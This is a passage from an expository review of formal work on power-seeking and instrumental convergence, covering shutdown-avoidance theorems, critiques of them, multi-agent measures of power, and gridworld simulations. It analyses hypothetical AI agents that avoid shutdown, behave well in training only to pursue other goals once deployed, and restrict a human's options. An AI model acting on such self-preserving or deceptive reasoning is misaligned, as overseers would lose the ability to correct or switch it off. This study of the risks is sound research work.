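Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others keep it running. In training, the agent never saw the shutdown state or any other state it can reach from the new one. Training therefore puts no limits on the rewards of these states, so swapping their rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well.

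The proof uses recurrent states, which the agent can be sure of returning to again and again. Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can expect to make to a recurrent state, where a visit on the next step counts as 1. The agent visits the shutdown state only once, so if the shutdown state has reward r_off and the recurrent state has reward r_rec, then on this scale shutting down is worth r_off and returning repeatedly to the recurrent state is worth at least V × r_rec.

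If V is greater than 1 and the agent's goal makes shutdown the best choice, then r_off is at least V × r_rec. Leaving aside the case where both rewards are zero, this means r_off is larger than r_rec. After the two rewards are swapped, the recurrent state is worth at least V × r_off and shutdown is worth only r_rec, so the agent does better by staying on. If n recurrent states have a V above 1, there are n such swaps, and the retargetability theorem implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

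For example, if the arm was trained in one workshop and is now used in another, where it can make a table, a stool or a crate and leave it on the bench forever, then n is 3, and at least 75% of the compatible goals favour staying on. With γ = 0.9, a product counts if it is first on the bench after 22 steps, since V is then 0.9²¹/0.1, or about 1.09. At 23 steps, V falls below 1. If γ were higher, more products would count, and the percentage would be higher.

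Krakovna and Kramar list several simplifying assumptions that they hope others will relax or test. They assume that the agent learns a goal during training, and that this goal is a random choice from the goals compatible with its training. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, that the agent is far-sighted, and that it can't get from the new state back to any state it saw in training.

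The assumption that the agent visits the shutdown state only once matters. In the 2021 model, an agent that is off keeps collecting the reward for being off, which is why the arm with γ = 0.9 did better by shutting down than by building a chair. If the arm collects that reward of 0.95 only once, the value of shutting down falls from 8.55 to about 0.86, and the arm builds the chair. Neither convention is obviously right, since an agent might care about what happens after someone switches it off. The ban on negative rewards also matters, because an agent that expected to lose reward at every step might shut down to stop the losses.

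The theorem also requires the shutdown state to be new to the agent. If trainers regularly switch an agent off and reward it for letting them, shutdown is one of the states it saw in training, and swapping that state's reward with another's may produce a goal that is inconsistent with its training. The theorem doesn't cover this agent unless it later meets an unfamiliar kind of shutdown.

The hardest assumption to accept is that the goal is chosen at random. Under this assumption, what the agent learned about familiar states has no bearing on what it wants in new ones. An arm that stopped on request in a hundred workshops would be no more likely to stop in the next one than an arm that had never learned to stop. Real learners do carry habits from one setting to another, though CoinRun shows that they can carry the wrong ones. So n/(n + 1) is best read as what to expect if training does not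 influence how the agent values new situations.

### Reward and what an agent learns from it

"Reward" has two meanings in this debate. In the theorems, a reward function represents what the agent wants, while in training, reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a neural network. Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) warns against assuming that a trained system wants the reward its trainers used. As Turner and Tadepalli summarise the point, reward changes the network and so affects how it behaves in new situations, but that doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward there.

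Suppose a robot arm gets a reward whenever a camera registers a finished chair. It might learn the goal of making chairs, or the goal of making the camera register chairs. It might also learn a routine for building chairs without having any goal. So even if most reward functions make it optimal to stay on, it doesn't follow that most reward functions would train an agent that stays on.

The compatible goal set already allows for part of this, because it includes goals other than the training reward. Turner and Tadepalli offer another reply, which they label speculation. A highly capable agent may develop internal goals, and different training rewards would probably give it different ones, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, trainers could redirect the agent by changing the reward, and the theorem would apply to the training process as a whole.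 This reply still holds only if training produces goals and not just routines.

Experiments with simple agents show that training can produce goals nobody intended. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to pursue the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, chopped as fast as it could, and then deforested new environments. In a third case, the reward itself was flawed. The agent was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

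None of these agents tried to gain power over anyone. The examples support the claim that learned goals can go wrong, but they don't show how often the wrong goals would favour avoiding shutdown. The keys example is perhaps the most relevant, because the agent came to value a means for its own sake. An agent that had often found power useful in training might come to value power in the same way, though that is a guess from one small example.

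### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

Thorstad's more basic objection to counting swapped goals is what he calls their motivational inertness. An agent acts on the goal it has. If it values being shut down at 3 and nothing else at more than 2, it will shut down. Rearranging these numbers so that another outcome comes first doesn't give the agent any reason to act differently.

He thinks the most natural way to make the swaps relevant is to claim that the agent could easily have ended up with a different goal. If so, an agent that accepts shutdown is lucky, and people who train many like it should expect most of them to resist. He answers with an example about himself, in which he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would give him a robber's values, but he doesn't think he came close to having them. Adding blackmail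 at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of possible arrangements that favour a crime from one in two to 18 in 24, yet the extra options don't make him any more likely to become a criminal. Likewise, an AI agent that learns reasonably well from reasonably good training may reliably arrive at decent values, however many bad ones are conceivable.

Defenders can reply that this takes the success of training for granted. We have long experience of how children turn out, and much less of how AI agents do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives an argument of this kind that doesn't depend on counting goals. It starts from a highly capable agent that has acquired some broad goal its trainers would not want. If the agent expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, it will behave well to get a high reward, and the reward then strengthens the goal that led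 it to behave well. Once the agent notices that training is over, it no longer has a reason to hold back. If this is right, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good goals. But the argument assumes that the agent already has a bad goal of the right kind and that it can tell training from deployment.

Thorstad doubts that the first of these will happen with systems built on language models. An agent that knows only about keys and chests can easily mistake one for the other, but a language model has learned from text on almost every subject and understands a good deal about what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused, saying that this would cause needless harm. He also objects that the theorems assume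 AI agents are intelligent enough to overpower humanity but unable to understand why they shouldn't.

The conversation shows that GPT-4o could recognise a monstrous plan and give good reasons against it. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do as an agent with a task to finish. An agent that was only behaving well for its supervisors would have given the same answer. Understanding a moral reason is also different from acting on it. Thorstad accepts this, but he thinks people who predict disaster have to show that AI agents will lack the motivation to act on moral reasons.

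Watching what a model does when someone is about to switch it off would be more informative than asking it about shutdown, but the result can be ambiguous. Suppose a language model is working through a list of sums, learns that its computer will soon shut down, and acts to keep the computer on. It may have done so in order to finish the sums, as Omohundro's chess robot would. It may also have thought that its user cared more about the sums than about the shutdown, and so been trying to follow unclear instructions. An experimenter can help to separate these explanations by telling the model plainly that the shutdown takes priority. If the model then complies, unclear instructions are the likelier explanation. The experimenter can also repeat the test when no sums are left, because a model that resists shutdown only to finish its work would then have no reason to resist.

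### Dreamland

The example with ten ways for the arm to be off showed how much the count depends on the modeller's choice of states. Thorstad uses this dependence in a mock safety proposal. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can go from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. In that case, the 2021 theorems imply that, for most goals, entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as staying out.

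If defenders of the theorems accept this prediction, then telling agents about Dreamland is a simple remedy for shutdown avoidance, and the threat would not be what Thorstad calls durable. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, they give up the assumption that every swap of rewards is equally relevant. The argument that agents avoid shutdown depends on that assumption.

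A defender's more promising reply is to concede that the states in Dreamland are much alike, and to count the kinds of outcome an agent might plausibly care about instead. For example, a chair differs from a boat in ways that matter to many possible goals, while counting a thousand sheep differs little from counting a thousand and one. Counted this way, shutdown and Dreamland are each one outcome among many, and most goals again favour something else. Thorstad is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that an agent would see through Dreamland. But this reply depends on which differences trained agents care about, and finding that out takes evidence about training.

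Another reply uses Tarsney's inclusion relation, which involves no swapping. If the agent can enter Dreamland as easily tomorrow as today, staying out today leaves it with every option Dreamland offers, plus others. If waiting has no downside, the agent has no reason to hurry, whatever its goal. The same is true of an ordinary off switch. But this favours waiting only weakly, because an agent that wants nothing outside Dreamland gains nothing by staying out.

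### How large is the bias?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI agent, Sia, has random desires, and asks what follows. He assumes that we expect her to like each possible outcome to the same degree, that she is as likely to like an outcome more than expected as to like it less by the same amount, and that her desires for different outcomes are independent. She can also care about her actions as well as their outcomes. If she loves calculating digits of π, for instance, she may not want to stop to turn humanity's atoms into something else.

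When Sia has just two options in a one-off decision, each is equally likely to be the better one for her. With three or more, some options can be more likely than others to be best. Gallow also assumes that the strength of her desire for each outcome follows the same bell curve. The expected value of a gamble is an average over its outcomes, so a very good outcome and a very bad one tend to cancel out. A guaranteed outcome has nothing to cancel it, so it is more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst. The size of this effect depends on the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of an option's outcomes, which is 1 for a guaranteed outcome, about 0.71 for a fair coin toss between two outcomes, and about 0.58 for an equal chance of three.

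If Sia has to choose among these three options, and no outcome appears in more than one of them, she picks the certain outcome with probability 37.5%, the coin toss with about 32% and the three-way gamble with about 30%. Gallow gives an example with similar probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. This is a small bias towards leaving less to chance. He also proves that each of n options has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ probability of being chosen, which is 25% for three options.

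Gallow finds that Sia has two other biases, towards keeping her present desires and towards choices that leave her more options later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources as such. Improving her own mind might leave more to chance, since she can't foresee what she would do afterwards. And if she only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would delay her. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

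Even odds between any two options can still make one first step much more likely than another, because many plans can share it. If 99 of Sia's 100 plans start with staying on, and each plan has a different certain outcome, there is a 99% chance that the best plan is one of those 99, as in the earlier count of alternatives to shutdown. The bias Gallow finds towards having more choices later arises for the same reason. He denies that it amounts to a bias towards power, though the two may coincide in a given decision. Thorstad reports Gallow's point that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The 99% figure also assumes that the 99 plans are separate things that Sia might want to different degrees, and Dreamland calls that assumption into question.

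Tarsney agrees with Gallow that an agent may dislike seeking power in itself, and that this aversion could outweigh any advantage of having power. But he replies that if we know nothing about an agent's desires, it is just as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so it may still be more likely to choose the more powerful position. He adds that the exact probability hardly matters when the stakes are so high, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

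Tarsney would rather know how likely an agent is to seek near-absolute power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. That depends on the agent's world. An agent that already expects to do very well without near-absolute power may not be tempted by it. And if the agent lives among many other powerful parties, as people do today, even the strongest can't hope to come close to absolute power, and pursuing it is usually dangerous. In such a world, Tarsney thinks, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what the agent will do.

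## When does one player's power come at another's expense?

Tarsney expected power to be at least partly rivalrous among agents that want different things. Proving something like this requires a measure of each agent's power in a game, which the single-agent version of POWER can't provide. In an MDP, the state determines how much an agent can achieve, but in a game that also depends on what the other players do. A game may also have several equilibria, some much better for a given player than others.

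Suppose the carpenter wants to make either a chair, which needs the saw, or a shelf, which needs the drill. The two goals are equally likely, and she gets a reward of 1 if she makes what she wants and 0 if she doesn't. The AI can occupy one of the tools all day. If it leaves both free, her best reward is 1 whichever goal she has. If it always occupies the saw, she can make a shelf but not a chair, so her best reward averages 1/2. If it finds out what she wants and takes the tool she needs, her best reward is always 0. Only the AI's strategy differs between the three cases.

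### POWER against given strategies

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) measures a player's power by how well that player could do if everyone else's strategy stayed fixed. It uses a Bayesian game, in which each player's type is first drawn at random from a probability distribution that everyone knows. A player's type determines its reward function, so it represents the player's goal. Each player sees its own type, and then they all choose actions at the same time. A strategy gives the probability of each action for each type the player might have.

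Write σ for the list of everyone's strategies, and σ₋ᵢ for the same list without player i's. Let fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) be the reward that player i can expect if it has goal tᵢ and takes action aᵢ while the others follow σ₋ᵢ. Then

POWER(i, σ) = the average over goals tᵢ of [the maximum over actions aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

If the AI always occupies the saw, the carpenter's POWER is the average of 0 for the chair and 1 for the shelf, or 1/2. Her strategy doesn't appear in the formula, so her POWER is the same whether she plays well or badly. The definition covers a single round of play, without discounting.

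Turner first considered defining power as what a player could enforce against the best efforts of everyone else. That would give the carpenter no power, even if the AI had no wish to obstruct her, and he decided it wasn't quite right. The researcher Adam Shimi pointed out in a comment that an advantage of this worst-case definition is that nobody has to work out what the other players will actually do.

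Later proposals for AI systems that protect human power involve the same choice. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the AI system assumes that a person plans cautiously, as if the system might do whatever is worst for her. But it calculates her power from what it expects everyone, including itself, to do. On this measure, someone who is sure to achieve whichever of k goals she chooses has a power of log₂ k, so losing four of eight such goals reduces her power from 3 to 2.

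*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives the same figure and adds axioms, one of which favours reliability. Under this axiom, a carpenter who is certain to succeed at making a chair but cannot make a shelf has more power than one with a 50% chance of making either, although both would have a POWER of 1/2.

### The constant-sum theorem

Stavrianos and Turner's theorem concerns constant-sum games, where the players' rewards add up to the same constant c whatever their goals and actions. For any strategies σ, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if σ is a Nash equilibrium.

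The proof is short. For each goal a player might have, its best action earns at least as much as the actions its strategy prescribes, because a maximum is never smaller than an average. Averaging over goals and adding up over players gives

POWER(1, σ) + … + POWER(n, σ) ≥ the players' total expected reward under σ = c

The equality holds because rewards add up to c in every outcome. The two sides of the inequality are equal only if the players' strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing its own strategy, whichever goal it has.

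It also follows that total POWER exceeds c by the total reward that players miss by not giving their best replies. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if the sides match and −1 if they don't, and the mismatcher gets the opposite, so c is 0. Suppose both always show heads. The matcher gets 1 and can't do better. The mismatcher gets −1 but could get 1 by switching to tails. Each therefore has a POWER of 1, and the total of 2 equals the reward the mismatcher misses by not switching. At the equilibrium, both players toss a fair coin. Each then expects exactly 0 from any action, so both have a POWER of 0.

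In the same way, two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, since each makes mistakes that the other could exploit. Stavrianos and Turner conclude that players' total POWER tends to fall as their strategies improve. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo found this odd because it means that players have more total POWER when they all play worse, even though they can't all be better off in a constant-sum game. He suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner replied that forcing the total to be constant would be misleading, because players who are easier to exploit give their opponents more opportunities.

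Whether total POWER falls depends on what counts as an improvement. Suppose the mismatcher always shows heads while the matcher tosses a coin. The matcher's POWER is 1 and the mismatcher's is 0. If the matcher switches to its best reply and always shows heads, its expected reward rises from 0 to 1, but total POWER rises from 1 to 2 because the matcher is now predictable. Total POWER falls if a player becomes harder to exploit while the other's strategy stays the same. When two players have one possible goal each, a player's POWER equals c minus the reward that the other player's strategy guarantees, so each point a player adds to its own guaranteed reward lowers its opponent's POWER by one point.

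### How much scarcity the theorem assumes

Shimi's main criticism was that the theorem formalizes something obvious, namely that if one player does better in a constant-sum game, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner answered that it hadn't been obvious to him. He had expected total POWER to be constant whatever the players did, and was surprised that this holds only at equilibrium. He also valued having a proof that used nearly the same definition as the single-agent theorems. Shimi then saw that he had misread part of the result, and became a bit more enthusiastic about it.

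His criticism still partly applies at equilibrium. As Stavrianos noted in a later post, a player's POWER at a Nash equilibrium is just its expected reward. In that case, the theorem only means that rewards that always add up to c also add up to c on average.

The assumption about goals is also strong, because the theorem applies to independent goals only if each player has just one possible goal. Suppose the carpenter might want a chair or a shelf, whichever goal the AI has. If her goal changes from the chair to the shelf while the AI's goal and both players' actions stay fixed, the AI's reward stays the same. The two rewards must still add up to c, so her reward stays the same too. This applies to every combination of actions, so her two goals were really one goal. If the players' goals do vary, they must vary together, so that whenever the carpenter wants a chair, the AI wants her not to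 have one.

Stavrianos hoped to prove the more general claim that POWER becomes scarcer as players' goals become less similar. Such a result would give us reason to fear AI agents whose goals are merely unrelated to ours, a case other researchers have explored in simulations. When a reader asked if gaining POWER tends to reduce other players' POWER in games that aren't constant-sum, Stavrianos answered that he and Turner only conjectured this.

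The theorem also doesn't describe how one player could take POWER from another. In a two-player constant-sum game where each player has one goal, each player's reward is the same at every equilibrium, so neither gains by moving from one equilibrium to another. To gain POWER at equilibrium, the AI has to change the game, perhaps by moving planks to its own rack before play begins. If the total stays at 10 and the AI's POWER rises from 5 to 8, the carpenter's falls from 5 to 2. But if the change also raises the total to 20, both can gain. A reader called Pattern similarly noted that in real life a new idea can open up options that weren't moves in the original game.

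Turner deliberately left out the power that comes from committing first. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel can force the other to swerve. In his website's copy of his post with Stavrianos, Turner now also warns against treating reward functions as goals, for the reasons he gives in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*.

### Players who want the same thing

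Games in which all players get the same reward are at the other extreme. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that total POWER in these games would equal the sum of each player's best-case POWER. This isn't true in general. Suppose, for example, that the AI and the carpenter each prepare parts for one of two designs. Each gets 1 if both choose design A, 1/2 if both choose design B, and 0 if they choose differently.

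If both choose A, each has a POWER of 1, which is the most the game allows. But both choosing B is also an equilibrium. If one player always chooses B, the other does best by choosing B too, so each has a POWER of 1/2 and the total is 1 instead of 2. In a third equilibrium, each chooses A with probability 1/3 and has a POWER of only 1/3. The suspicion is therefore correct only for the best equilibrium.

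The carpenter has less POWER at B than at A, but the AI hasn't taken any from her. Moving from B to A would double both players' POWER. A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in Terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), correctly makes the weaker claim that when players share rewards, the combination of actions that is best for one is best for all.

Even when players have identical goals, their total influence over an outcome can be limited. In the later post, which he describes as unreviewed, Stavrianos measures a player's influence by how much learning that player's action changes the expected outcome. Suppose four players each toss a coin, and each gets a reward equal to the total number of heads. The reward has a variance of 1, and each coin contributes 1/4. Stavrianos proves that such contributions never add up to more than the variance of the outcome. So with more players, each tends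 to have a smaller share of the influence.

### Measuring conflict between players

Most games lie between these extremes. In *Question about defining alignment in simple setting*, Turner asked what information we would need, besides the table of payoffs, to calculate how well two players' interests match. The follow-up post on alignment starts from two inequalities:

total reward obtained ≤ highest total the players could obtain together ≤ total if each separately got its favourite outcome

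The difference between the first two quantities measures failure of coordination, and the difference between the last two measures conflict of interests. The proposed measure of alignment, α, is the negative of the second difference. It is 0 if a single outcome is best for everyone, and negative otherwise.

In the earlier game with ten planks, the players get a total of 6 at the equilibrium and could get 10 by sharing. Each player's favourite outcome is worth 8 to that player, and these add up to 16. The inequalities are therefore 6 ≤ 10 ≤ 16, and α is −6. In matching pennies, the highest total is 0 and the two favourite outcomes add up to 2, so α is −2. In the game with designs A and B, α is 0, and any loss comes from poor coordination.

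In the more destructive version of that game, each player's favourite outcome is for both to share, so α rises from −6 to 0. Yet the AI and the carpenter each still want as many planks as possible for themselves. This suggests that α depends at least as much on which outcomes are available as on how similar the players' goals are. It is also still an equilibrium for both players to grab, so even perfect alignment by this measure doesn't ensure a good result.

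The follow-up post describes another weakness of α. Adding a far-fetched outcome that would be wonderful for one player, such as winning the lottery, can change α drastically even though the outcome will never happen. The post also considers the covariance of the players' rewards, which is −1 at the equilibrium of matching pennies. But covariance is always 0 if the players' actions aren't random, however much their interests align or conflict. The post does not resolve how α relates to the scarcity of POWER.

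Even a small conflict can leave everyone with little. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) studies people who act through AI agents. It shows that some games have only one equilibrium, in which the people do arbitrarily worse than they could have done, even though they control their agents perfectly and the agents' preferences are almost identical.

The traveller's dilemma shows how a small conflict can have this effect. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If they name the same number, both get that amount. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Their rewards never differ by more than 4, and they can get 100 each by both naming 100. But a player can then get 101 by naming 99 instead, and from any shared number above 2, a player gains by naming one less. The only equilibrium is for both to name 2, where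 each has a POWER of 2. Here α is 200 − 202 = −2, as in matching pennies, but almost all the POWER that the players lack at equilibrium is wasted.

### Power over another player

None of these measures directly describes what one player can do to another. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) defines one that does, for AI agents that learn to work as a team. One agent's power over another is how much it could reduce the other's reward by acting against it for a single step, while everyone otherwise follows their usual policies. If all its actions would do the same harm, it has no power over the other agent.

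Applied to the games above, the two measures can give very different results:

| Situation | POWER of each player | Power of each over the other |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, both show heads | 1 and 1 | Matcher 0, mismatcher 2 |
| Matching pennies, both toss a coin | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Designs, both choose A | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Designs, both choose B | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

One player can have power over another even when their goals don't conflict, though a conflict can give a player a reason to use that power. When both players choose design A, they want exactly the same thing and have as much POWER as possible, but either could make the other worse off by switching to B. In matching pennies, the players' interests are completely opposed, but neither can make the other worse off when both toss coins.

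Li and Dennis want agents to avoid depending too much on partners who might fail or turn against them. They reduce each agent's reward by λ times the power that others have over that agent. In their simplest example, an agent can choose a risky option that earns 3 but lets its partner reduce this to 0, or a safe option that always earns 2. The risky option is worth 3 − 3λ after the penalty, so the agent prefers the safe one if λ is above 1/3.

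With this penalty, an agent's payoff depends on the policies themselves as well as on the resulting actions, so Nash's theorem no longer guarantees an equilibrium. Li and Dennis prove that one still exists by constructing another game, in which an adversary sometimes takes over a partner's action for one step. Any equilibrium of that game is also an equilibrium of the original game with the penalty. They state the result for any λ, but their proof treats λ as a probability, so it covers only values from 0 to 1. The result shows that a team of agents that all guard against one another can be stable if their designers build in the penalty.

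They also tested the idea in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. Two cooks can share a nearby pot or use private pots farther away, and a wrong ingredient in the shared pot spoils the soup. The team makes nine soups if one cook uses the shared pot and eight if both use private pots. With λ at 0.25, one training method reduced the team's reward from about 105 to 94, while the power over the two cooks fell from 217 and 204 to 86 and 77. In a second version, a wrong ingredient caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points. With a much smaller λ, the same method again reduced the reward by about a tenth, and the power over each cook fell from more than 100,000 to less than 140.

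The measure covers one hostile step at a time, and Li and Dennis leave longer sequences of steps to later work. By this measure, an AI that could take one plank a day would never have much power over the carpenter, though it could take all her planks within a few weeks.

*A mathematical theory of power* (2024) instead considers what would happen if the more powerful player's attitude to the other changed. In one example, God chooses between two outcomes worth 100 and −100 to Man, who has no choice to make. Man gets 100 if God favours him and −100 if God is against him, so God has total potential power over Man. An AI that would never hurt the carpenter could still have great potential power over her if a change in its attitude would ruin her.

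The economists Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, measure both kinds of power in one framework. An agent's freedom is the set of outcomes it could bring about for itself by having different preferences, while everyone else's stay fixed. Its power over others is the set of outcomes it could bring about for them in the same way. They study rules under which nobody gains by lying about their preferences.

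Suppose the workshop has one saw and one drill, and the AI picks first. It can take either tool, and the carpenter gets the one that's left, so the AI's choice determines her outcome and she has no freedom and no power over the AI. Basteck and Lojkine show that rules for dividing such objects face a trade-off if they are efficient and neither individuals nor groups can manipulate them. Rules that can give any agent a completely free choice in some circumstances also create situations where one agent has the greatest possible power over another, whereas rules that keep this power to a minimum fix in advance who will have more freedom. But if somebody buys a second saw and drill, the AI has the same freedom as before and no power over the carpenter, who can now choose either tool herself.

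## What happens in simulations where an AI and a human have unrelated goals?

Stavrianos and Turner proved their theorem for players whose rewards always add up to the same total, so it doesn't cover an AI whose goals are simply unrelated to ours. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the AI safety company Gladstone AI, and Simon Suo explored that case with small simulations in *Instrumental convergence* (2022). They put two agents, which they called the human and the AI, on maps of square cells (gridworlds), where an agent can stay put or step to a neighbouring cell. Even when the agents' goals were unrelated, positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other.

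Whether the human thereby loses power depends on how Harris and Suo measured power and on what the agents' goals were about.

### The human learns first

A state in the two-agent gridworlds is a pair of positions, one for each agent, and both agents move at the same time. A goal gives each state its own random reward between 0 and 1. The procedure has three steps:

1. The AI moves at random while the human learns the optimal policy for her goal.
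2. Harris and Suo freeze the human's policy, and the AI learns the policy that earns it the most reward against her.
3. They repeat this for many pairs of goals and calculate how much reward each agent collects on average from each state.

The randomly moving AI represents a world where nobody has built the AI yet, so its parts behave like the rest of nature. Freezing the human represents the assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that they would seem to stand still.

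Write V_H(s) and V_A(s) for the total discounted reward that the human and the AI collect from state s under these policies, and R_H(s) and R_A(s) for their rewards in s itself. Then

POWER_H(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over pairs of goals of [V_H(s) − R_H(s)]

POWER_A(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over pairs of goals of [V_A(s) − R_A(s)]

(In the main text of the posts, the human's formula subtracts R_A(s), but this looks like a slip, and an appendix has R_H(s). The numbers are the same either way, because both rewards average 1/2.)

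The formulas look like the single-agent one, but only the AI's POWER is still the most that an agent could get. The human's POWER is what she gets by following her policy, which was optimal when the AI moved at random but may no longer be.

Stavrianos and Turner's definition would instead measure the human's POWER by her best reply to the AI, whether or not she ever plays it. The two definitions can give very different values. In matching pennies again, suppose the human is the mismatcher and gets a slightly higher reward for showing heads than for showing tails. Against an opponent that tosses a coin, she learns to show heads every time. An AI that then learns to match her will win every round. Her POWER is about −1 by Harris and Suo's definition, because she keeps showing heads, but about 1 by Stavrianos and Turner's, because she could switch to tails.

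Because the order of learning is fixed, each pair of goals almost always leads to one pair of policies. If both agents instead adapted to each other until they reached a Nash equilibrium, there could be several equilibria, and POWER might have no single value. As Harris explains in the first post of the series, they found these policies by value iteration, a standard algorithm for working out the best policy in a known environment. The results are therefore calculations about ideal agents in tiny worlds and don't involve the kind of AI system that companies deploy.

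### Nine cells

The smallest two-agent experiment used a three-by-three grid. Each agent could be in any of the nine cells, so there were 81 joint states. The simulation calculated the human's POWER and the AI's POWER in each state. The correlation between the two across the 81 states is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

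When the two agents had identical goals, the correlation was necessarily 1, because both agents then get the same reward at every step. The human had more POWER in the centre, where she had more moves available, than in a corner. But she gained even more from having the AI in the centre, because an AI that shares her goal and has adapted to her habits makes better use of a good position than she does. Her POWER was 0.9206 with the AI in the centre and herself in a corner, and 0.9139 the other way round.

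With unrelated goals, the human had the most POWER when she was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. Her POWER was lower if the AI was in the centre too. The AI also had the most POWER when it was in the centre, but the human's position hardly affected its POWER, apparently because the AI could exploit her frozen policy almost perfectly from anywhere. The correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's was about −0.5.

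Harris and Suo call this pattern instrumental misalignment by default. Two agents show it if giving them independent goals is enough to make the correlation between their POWERs negative. Agents can also compete without showing this pattern. Two friends playing the building game Minecraft may both do better in the same states overall because they can build things together, but they may still compete for a block of gold that only one of them can mine.

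Harris and Suo also asked how similar the goals had to be before the negative correlation disappeared. They gave the two agents identical goals with probability β and unrelated goals otherwise, which makes the correlation between their rewards equal to β. The correlation between their POWERs reached zero when β was about 0.2.

That figure depends heavily on this way of mixing goals. At β = 0.2, one AI in five has exactly the human's goal and the other four have goals unrelated to hers. An AI that always shared a little of her goal could have the same reward correlation and behave quite differently. With this mixture, the POWER of each state is simply a weighted average:

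POWER at β = β × POWER with identical goals + (1 − β) × POWER with unrelated goals

So the crossing point depends on the two extreme cases and the line between them. The researchers also point out that the correlation between rewards is a poor measure of how safe an AI's goal is. An AI might agree with the human about nearly every state, but its favourite state might be the one she likes least. It would head for that state, and she would do badly despite the high correlation.

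### The maze and the blocked corridor

The third post moved the agents to a maze with 31 open cells, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint states, and kept their goals unrelated throughout. Harris and Suo varied two things. The first was the discount factor. With γ = 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for only a hundredth of its face value, while with γ = 0.99 a reward 50 steps away still counts for about 60%. The second was whether the agents could occupy the same cell. If they couldn't, one agent could stand in the other's way, and there were 31 × 30 = 930 states. The correlations between the agents' POWERs were as follows:

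| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four are negative, but forbidding the agents to share a cell had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents.

Short-sighted agents care mostly about the next move. In one example where the agents could share cells, the human's POWER was 0.680 with the AI beside her in a corridor and 0.653 with the AI at a junction, where it had more moves available. When the agents could block each other, the order reversed, and her POWER was 0.640 with the AI beside her and 0.651 with it at the junction. The AI also did worse when the human was next to it, so both agents benefited from keeping their distance. This shared interest made the correlation less negative.

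Far-sighted agents used blocking differently. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner. When the human was in one of two cells in that corridor and the AI was two steps from a position where it could block the exit, the human's POWER was especially low and the AI's was at its highest. Blocking was valuable to the AI even though nobody had written it into its goals. The effect surprised Harris and Suo, who saw it appear fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9 as they raised the discount factor.

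The corridor is the closest these experiments come to giving one agent power over another. The AI can affect where the human can go, and it does better when it has that ability. But having the option was worth more to the AI than using it, because to trap the human it has to stand at the mouth of the corridor, where it gives up many of its own moves. When a reader compared this kind of sacrifice to a car buyer publicly committing to pay no more than $5,000, Harris replied that the AI here preferred preserving its own options to limiting the human's. High POWER near the corridor therefore doesn't show that the AI would usually block it.

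When agents could share cells, the correlation was weaker for far-sighted agents (−0.32) than for short-sighted ones (−0.54). This complicates an idea from the first post. In the single-agent maze, Harris found that a short-sighted agent's POWER was high at every junction, whereas a far-sighted agent's was concentrated near the centre. He thought this hinted at competition between far-sighted agents, since many of them would value the same few places, though he drew no firm conclusion. But agents that value the same place need not come into conflict if they can both occupy it.

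### Why the agents affected each other without touching

As long as the agents could walk through each other, neither could restrict the other's movements. They still affected each other, because every pair of positions had its own random reward. For example, the human might be in a cell worth 0.9 to her, and a single step by the AI at the far end of the maze could reduce that to 0.2. "Unrelated goals" here means that one agent's rewards can't be predicted from the other's. The agents still aren't indifferent to each other, since each one's reward depends as much on the other's position as on its own.

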